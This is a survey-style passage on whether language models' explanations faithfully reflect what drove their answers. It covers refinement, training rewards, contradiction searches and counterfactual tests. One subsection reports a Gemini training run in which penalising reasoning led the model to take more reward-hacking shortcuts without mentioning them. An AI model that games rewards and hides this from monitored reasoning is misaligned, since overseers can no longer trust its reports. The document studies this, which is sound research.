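When a model explains its answer after giving it, it can revise the explanation without changing the answer. Wang and Atanasova (2025), in *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, tested whether revision makes same-model post-hoc explanations more faithful. The model answers and explains, then receives feedback on the explanation and rewrites it, for up to three rounds. Its weights don't change.

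The experiments tested two kinds of feedback. One is the model's own criticism of its explanation, written in ordinary sentences. The other is a list of the five input words that mattered most to the answer, obtained either by prompting the model itself or from measurements based on its attention weights or gradients.

Wang and Atanasova checked the results with much the same test that Yuan and colleagues used for G-TEx. They made 20 versions of each question, each with an adjective or adverb inserted, and counted an explanation as unfaithful if the inserted word changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it. The table gives the average rate of unfaithful explanations for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI.

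| Explanation | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First version | 54.8% |
| Most typical of 20 samples | 49.7% |
| Revised after written self-criticism | 47.6% |
| Revised with words the model listed | 37.2% |
| Revised with words from gradients | 36.3% |
| Revised with words from attention weights | 36.0% |

Lists of words helped much more than self-criticism, and the model's own list was almost as good as the measured ones. Wang and Atanasova take this as evidence that the models can identify what mattered to their answers. But another model might have chosen much the same words from the text, and the experiment doesn't include one for comparison.

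As with G-TEx, the scores could have improved partly because the explanations repeat more of the input. The explanations grew longer with each round as the failure rate fell, but length is not the only reason for the improvement, since self-criticism produced the longest explanations and the smallest gains.

### Rewarding a model for reporting what influenced it

Cheah and colleagues used a stricter test, which also penalises an explanation for citing things that made no difference to the answer. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. If the insertion doesn't change the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

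Their measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose 100 insertions have these results:

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | 40 | 10 |
| Didn't change the answer | 10 | 40 |

Phi-CCT = (40 × 40 − 10 × 10) / √(50 × 50 × 50 × 50) = 0.6

A model that mentioned every insertion would score 0 here, although it would pass Wang and Atanasova's test perfectly.

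Cheah and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion would change their own answers. The correlation between predictions and results rose from near zero to more than 0.66. But when the models had to explain their answers, they struggled to mention the influences they could now detect. A model can evidently have information about its own behaviour that it leaves out of its explanations.

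Reinforcement learning worked better. The model received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise. Phi-CCT rose from near zero to as much as 0.664 on the kinds of question used in training, and reached 0.691 on StrategyQA, which the training data didn't include. The researchers found no sign that the models had learned to copy long stretches of the question or to cut their explanations short.

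The improvement didn't transfer well to other kinds of influence. Training on random words made Llama somewhat better at reporting the influence of a user's opinion, but training on opinions didn't help it with random words. Qwen showed no such transfer. So a developer can't assume that a model trained to report harmless insertions will also report the influences that hint tests examine. As in joint training, the training may change the model's answers as well as its explanations.

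### Penalising what the reasoning contains

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which training put pressure on a model's written reasoning. A penalty for *reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing the task as intended, was accidentally applied to that reasoning.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned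 ones roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline, although it comes from only two runs. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Cheah and colleagues' reward creates the opposite incentive, because a model loses it by leaving out an influence the researchers measured.

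## When do explanations contradict the answer or one another?

A system's explanations can be inconsistent in three ways. An explanation may support a different answer from the one the system gave, two explanations may contradict each other, or the system may give different reasons when asked the same question again. The land rover pair, "A land rover is being driven across a river" and "A vehicle is crossing a river", can illustrate all three.

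| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The explanation supports a different answer | The system answers "neutral" but explains that "A land rover is a vehicle" |
| Two explanations contradict each other | The system writes "A land rover is a vehicle" for this pair and "A land rover is not a vehicle" for another |
| Repeated runs give different reasons | The first run produces "A land rover is a vehicle", and the second produces "Being driven across a river means crossing it" |

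The two reasons in the last row are compatible, and both support "entailment". Different but compatible reasons are therefore a weaker warning sign than contradictory ones, although the user still can't tell which reason determined the answer.

### Explanations that support a different answer

A separate explainer trains on correct answers, so it sees no examples in which the input and the label disagree. Because the input nearly always determines the label in this data, the explainer can learn to write good explanations while making little use of the label. If the task model then wrongly answers "neutral" for the land rover pair, the explainer may still write "A land rover is a vehicle". Or it may follow the label, like Jang and Lukasiewicz's explainer, which wrote "A bird is not a duck" to justify a wrong answer.

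The task model's mistakes are hard to add to the training data because nobody has written explanations for them. Pairing a wrong answer with the human explanation of the right one would teach the explainer to contradict the answer. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues avoided this when they trained CAuSE, their separate explainer for frozen image-and-text classifiers. CAuSE learned to write explanations only from examples the classifier got right, and for the rest it learned only to reproduce the classifier's prediction.

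The CAuSE paper also tests a plain version of the explainer, trained only to imitate human explanations. In one case, the classifier wrongly labelled a meme offensive, and the plain explainer wrote "not offensive because not offensive". CAuSE's explanation, "offensive because it promotes harmful stereotypes", agrees with the prediction but could apply to almost any offensive meme.

The plain explainer's output matched one classifier's predictions with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false predictions) of 93 out of 100 on e-SNLI-VE, but only 69 on hateful memes and 60 on VQA-X, which has 3,129 possible answers. CAuSE's additional training losses raised these scores by two points or less. Both explainers received the classifier's internal vector but not its answer in words, so they had to work out the answer as well as explain it. An explainer that receives the label as text should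 match it more easily.

Self-rationalising models that answer first have a similar gap in their training, because the explanation always follows the correct label in the training text. A model that writes a wrong label therefore has to continue from a combination of input and label that was rare or absent in training. Its internal states may still favour the wrong answer and steer the explanation towards it, but the training loss doesn't require this.

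Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, found a mismatch between answer and explanation in a jointly trained model that answers questions about images. The model correctly answered "no" when asked whether a colour photograph was old. After the researchers removed the people from the photograph, it still answered "no" but gave the explanation "It is in black and white". That explanation is false and would better support the answer "yes".

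CAuSE produced nearly the same phrase for a different image. Asked whether a storm was going on, it answered "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this may expose a shortcut, since the image was black and white. But both systems were trained on VQA-X, and the phrase may be common in that dataset's explanations.

### Measuring agreement between explanation and answer

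Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested ways of measuring whether an explanation agrees with a model's answer. CC-SHAP compares the inputs behind the two, whereas these measures ask how much the explanation improves a simulator's prediction of the answer. To check the measures themselves, Chan and colleagues used an artificial explanation that agrees perfectly by design, namely the model's own answer. For the land rover pair, it would be just "entailment". They set three requirements:

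1. This artificial explanation should score higher than any other.
2. Rewording it should hardly affect the score, while replacing it with a different answer should change the score a lot.
3. The score should not depend on whether the model's answers are correct.

The table compares three simulators, all with the T5-base architecture. Wiegreffe and colleagues had used the first kind, and Hase and colleagues had used one much like the second. The first two columns of results show how many points the artificial explanation added to the simulator's accuracy. The last two show how much that gain differed between the model's right and wrong answers (lower is better).

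| Simulator | Gain, e-SNLI | Gain, newer CoS-E | Right–wrong difference, e-SNLI | Right–wrong difference, newer CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then learns correct labels | −1.7 | 21.2 | 20.2 | 22.6 |
| Pretrained, then learns the model's answers | 9.1 | 22.2 | 33.0 | 25.5 |
| No pretraining, learns the model's answers | 54.8 | 23.5 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

A pretrained simulator can probably predict about nine in ten of the model's answers on e-SNLI from the sentence pair alone, so even a perfect explanation can improve its accuracy only a little. It will predict the model's correct answers more easily than its wrong ones, so an explanation can help more when the model is wrong. Two systems could therefore score differently because one makes more mistakes, even if their explanations agree with their answers equally well.

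Chan and colleagues proposed the third simulator, which starts from random weights and so has no prior knowledge of language. It did much better on the first and third requirements but had more trouble with the second. On the newer CoS-E release, replacing the artificial explanation with a different answer changed its score by 26 points, compared with 84 for the first simulator.

They also tested the idea on people. Five annotators acted as simulators for 50 questions, once in plain English and once with every letter shifted one place ("hello" became "ifmmp"), because people can't forget their own language. The artificial explanation raised their accuracy by 52 points in plain English and 72 points in the coded version.

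An explanation that merely repeats the answer can score very well, as in the label-recovery tests, so high agreement is only weak evidence of faithfulness. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

### Searching for contradictory explanations

Contradictions between two explanations are harder to find, because each one may look fine by itself. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind!*, built an automatic search for them. They tested a version of ExplainThenPredict, the pipeline in which a second network chooses the label from the explanation alone. One of the contradictions they found starts from the premise that a guy in a red jacket is snowboarding in midair:

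1. The system receives the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow". It answers "entailment" and explains that "Snowboarding is done outside."
2. The search creates statements that contradict this explanation, including "Snowboarding is not done outside."
3. A reverse model, trained to write a hypothesis from a premise and an explanation, receives this contradictory statement. It proposes the hypothesis "The guy is outside."
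4. The original system receives the same premise with the new hypothesis. It answers "contradiction" and explains that "Snowboarding is not done outside."
5. The search counts a success because the new explanation exactly matches one of the statements from step 2.

The search keeps the premise fixed because many explanations contradict each other only in the same context. For example, "There is a dog in the image" and "There is no dog in the image" can both be true if they describe different images. General claims such as "A woman is a person" and "A woman is not a person" conflict in any context, so the search could change the whole input for those.

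Camburu and colleagues created the contradictory statements by deleting "not" or "n't" wherever it appeared, or by moving the explanation's content into a template for another label. The second method turned "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" into "Eat implies sleep". The bad grammar mattered little because the reverse model had learned to produce ordinary hypotheses. The two methods covered all but 2.6% of the test items.

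The search found 1,044 contradictory pairs from 9,824 test items. Many repeated the same two explanations with a slightly different hypothesis, and removing these duplicates left 540. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of the 540 by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. At that rate, about 443 of the 540 contradictions would be realistic, or 4.5 per 100 test items.

The search uses questions chosen to provoke contradictions, so its results don't show how often ordinary users would meet one. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand failed. But the search misses any contradiction worded differently from the prepared statements, so there are probably more than it found.

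### Faulty reasoning or unfaithful reporting

A contradiction has two possible causes, bad decisions and inaccurate explanations. Camburu and colleagues illustrate them with a model that answers two questions about the same image. When asked whether the image shows an animal, the model answers "yes" because there is a dog. When asked whether a Husky is visible, it answers "no" because there is no dog.

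The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question but not the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the model's vision. Alternatively, it may have detected the dog both times and correctly classified it as not a Husky. Its second answer would then be right, but the explanation for that answer would be unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues did not try to determine which kind of error caused the contradictions they found.

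In their pipeline, the second network predicts the correct label from a human explanation almost 97% of the time, so a contradictory explanation is very likely to lead to a different label. This design makes it rare for an explanation to support a different answer from the one the pipeline gives, but it doesn't stop two explanations from contradicting each other.

### A faster search with background knowledge

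*KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!* (Jang, Majumder and colleagues, 2023) improves how the search creates contradictory statements. Besides removing negations, the method adds them to simple sentences. It also uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts and word relations, to replace adjectives and adverbs with their opposites and the final noun with an unrelated one.

On WT5-base, the older search tried 24 million contradictory statements over 10 days and found contradictions for 2.2% of e-SNLI test items. The new search found them for 12.9% after trying 88,000 statements in 40 minutes. The estimated contradiction rate therefore depends heavily on how good the search is.

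Jang and colleagues compared WT5, which writes the answer and explanation as one text, with NILE, which writes an explanation for each label and then chooses among them. They used two measures:

- success rate = test items with at least one contradiction / all test items
- hit rate = contradictions found / contradictory statements tried

| System, e-SNLI | Success rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| WT5-base | 12.9% | 1.7% |
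| NILE | 3.1% | 2.3% |

NILE looks four times better on the first measure and somewhat worse on the second, probably because the search tried far fewer statements against it. For WT5, the search tried about nine statements per test item (88,000 / 9,824) and found about 1.2 contradictions per affected item. If NILE produced a similar number of contradictions per affected item, the search tried fewer than two statements per test item. NILE's explanations may have fitted the rules for creating contradictions less often.

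The share of items with a contradiction matters more to a user, but a fair comparison would need the same number of attempts against each system. Explanations that people prefer may not be more consistent, either. On the older CoS-E release, human raters preferred WT5's explanations to CAGE's, yet the search found contradictions for more of WT5's items. The difference was small, though, at about nine items against four out of 950.

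### Repair by adding background facts

Jang and colleagues also tried to prevent contradictions by adding facts from ConceptNet to the input. For each thing that the input mentions, they selected one fact using a weight:

s = w × N / Nᵣ

Here *w* is ConceptNet's weight for the fact, *N* is the number of facts found, and *Nᵣ* is the number of those with the same type of relation, such as "is a". The formula favours less common relations. They turned the selected facts into sentences and placed these after the input.

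In one example, the premise described a man riding a dirt bike through the air in the desert. WT5 answered "entailment" for "A man is on a motorbike" and explained that a dirt bike is a motorbike. For "The man is riding a motorbike", it answered "contradiction" and explained that a dirt bike is not a motorbike. When it was also given the fact that a dirt bike is a motorcycle, it answered "entailment" with the correct explanation both times. Adding this fact corrected the second answer as well as its explanation, which suggests that faulty reasoning was at least part of the original problem.

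| System and dataset | Success rate, before | Success rate, with facts | Hit rate, before | Hit rate, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WT5, e-SNLI | 12.88% | 11.45% | 1.70% | 1.19% |
| NILE, e-SNLI | 3.13% | 2.42% | 2.27% | 1.99% |
| WT5, CoS-E | 0.95% | 0.84% | 0.12% | 0.09% |
| CAGE, CoS-E | 0.42% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0.01% |

Every figure fell, although the drop in WT5's success rate on e-SNLI was not statistically significant. The overall improvement was smaller than the dirt bike example suggests. With the facts added, the search no longer found contradictions for 58% of the items where it had found them before, but about 20% of the contradictions in the repaired systems were new. The large relative improvement for CAGE is a difference of about three questions. Human ratings of the explanations stayed about the same or rose slightly after the repair.

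### The missing comparison with a separate explainer

Camburu and colleagues tested a pipeline, and Jang and colleagues tested two pipelines and a joint model. Neither search included an ordinary task model with a separate explainer, so the results can't show whether separate explainers contradict themselves more or less often than self-rationalising models.

Later work hasn't filled this gap. Yeh and colleagues attacked only jointly trained models, replacing words in questions with near-synonyms and removing objects from images. Some of these changes were not neutral. They changed "Is this at an event?" to "Is this at an invitational?", which has a narrower meaning. They also removed objects that the human explanation mentioned but the question and answer didn't, so a good explanation sometimes had to change. Still, the model answered "no" to the invitational question and explained that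 "There are no people in the picture", although the picture showed people in costume. Like Jang and colleagues, they reduced such errors by adding background knowledge, which they obtained from GPT-4o.

The dirt bike example shows why a separate explainer would not solve the problem by itself. Suppose a frozen task model gives WT5's two conflicting answers. Unless it finds some other relevant difference between the two hypotheses, an explainer that follows each label will probably write that a dirt bike is a motorbike and then that it isn't. An explainer that ignores the labels can correctly write that it is a motorbike both times, but its second explanation will then contradict the answer. Giving background facts to the explainer alone won't help, because the task model's answer needs to change.

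Researchers could easily run the missing test by applying the same search, with the same number of attempts, to a joint T5 model and to a T5 task model with a separate explainer. *Cross-Examiner* (2025) uses follow-up questions to find contradictions between a language model's explanation and its other answers. This method would also work for both designs. Researchers would put the questions to the task model, whichever model wrote the explanation.

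### Self-written counterfactuals that don't work

A language model can also explain an answer by describing a change to the input that would have led to a different answer. For example, it might predict a high risk of heart disease for a patient with a systolic blood pressure of 135, then say that it would have predicted a low risk at 110. This *self-generated counterfactual* is easy to test by giving the model the changed record in a new conversation. If the model still predicts a high risk, its explanation contradicts its behaviour.

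In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on predictions about income, house prices and heart disease. The inputs had only two to four features, so the researchers could query each model on every possible combination of values and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction. The income task, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education, giving 1,920 inputs.

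When the models could make any change, 97% of their counterfactuals for the income task worked. This fell to 36% when they were asked for the smallest change that would work. The unrestricted changes were often so large that they explained little. Asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the maximum for every feature in 46% of cases: 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. When asked for the smallest change, no model found it in more than 32% of cases on any of the three tasks.

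Random variation in the models' answers was not the main cause of the failures. Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways and sampled new predictions from Llama 3.3 70B. They found that 91.4% of the model's counterfactuals that had originally failed also failed with all 50 versions. The failures were also not simply due to difficulty comparing distances, since the reasoning models could do that almost perfectly.

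In a sample of 30 reasoning traces, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never tried to predict its own response. It often wrote about the decision as if another model would make it. Explicit instructions to predict its own behaviour raised its success rate on house prices only from 21% to 23%.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found much better results with larger models on text. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models edited film reviews and e-SNLI sentences to reverse their own predictions. The table shows how often the edits worked, averaged over three ways of asking.

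| Task | Llama 1B | Llama 70B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 4% | 89% | 12% | 87% |
| e-SNLI | 20% | 89% | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success.

The tasks probably account for much of the difference. Changing "dull" to "engaging" should reverse almost any competent model's classification of a review, so a model can succeed by using general knowledge of language. Finding the smallest change in age that reverses an income prediction requires information about the model's own decision threshold.

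The prompt also affected the results. In one version, the models first listed the words behind their prediction and then edited only those. These edits overlapped most with the words people had marked as important in 15 of 20 settings, and they stayed closest to the original text in 15 of 20. But they did not reverse the prediction more reliably. In 12 of the 20 settings, the models were best at reversing it when the original question and answer stayed in the conversation. A developer who judged the explanations only by how closely they matched human reasoning could therefore choose the wrong prompt.

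Neither study tested counterfactuals written by another model, so neither shows whether a model is better at writing them for its own answers. But a separate program can check each proposed change by querying the task model before showing the change to the user. With 1,920 possible inputs, the program could try them all and find the smallest change every time, as Mayne and colleagues did. It couldn't try every edit to ordinary text, but it could still discard those that don't change the model's answer.

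### Different reasons on different runs

Running the same model again can change its answer, its explanation or both. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) notes that the output of hosted models can vary even with settings that should make it deterministic, such as greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

If the answer changes, the explanation usually should too. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) measures stability as the share of runs that give the most common answer. If a model favours one party in 14 of 20 runs and the other party in 6, its stability is 70%, and 84 of the 190 possible pairs of runs (44%) contain opposite answers. Explanations that differ within those pairs may each describe their own run faithfully. A test of whether explanations are consistent should therefore compare runs that gave the same answer, or at least report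 same-answer and opposite-answer pairs separately.

Wording can also make explanations look less stable than they are. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend a financial adviser or rate a prompt's risk, and to rank the three factors that influenced them most. They repeated the same request and counted how many of the three positions changed.

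| Task | Positions changed, free wording | Positions changed, fixed list of names |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an adviser | 93% | 24% |
| Rating a prompt's risk | 86% | 24% |

Most of the apparent instability disappeared when the models had to choose from a fixed list, because a paraphrase no longer counted as a change. About one position in four still changed. Some of these changes may be minor, since swapping the first two factors changes two positions without changing the reasons.

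A model can list the same factors every time it explains a recommendation and still be wrong about which ones influenced it most. Pawar and colleagues altered each factor in turn and recorded how often the recommendation changed. In 57.6% of the adviser cases, at least one factor the model had left out had more influence than the weakest factor it had listed. Repeating the question can't reveal this error if the model always leaves out the same factor.

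Explanations also vary with the form of the request. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models on whether two records describe the same thing and found that different prompts often produced conflicting counterfactuals for the same prediction.

Asking for an explanation can also make a model's answers more or less stable. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models assigned numerical probabilities to phrases such as "very unlikely", and asking them to explain usually made their answers vary less. But GPT-5.4-nano's answers for "impossible" varied more because, as its explanations showed, in some runs it had estimated how likely the prompt itself was to occur as natural language. Comparing runs exposed this misunderstanding, which a single explanation might have hidden.

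A separate explainer could easily appear more stable. If it is deterministic and receives only the input and the answer, it will produce the same explanation whenever those two are the same, even if the task model relied on *vehicle* in one run and on the repeated word *river* in the next. That stability would come from the explainer's lack of access to the task model, so it would not be evidence that the explanation is faithful.
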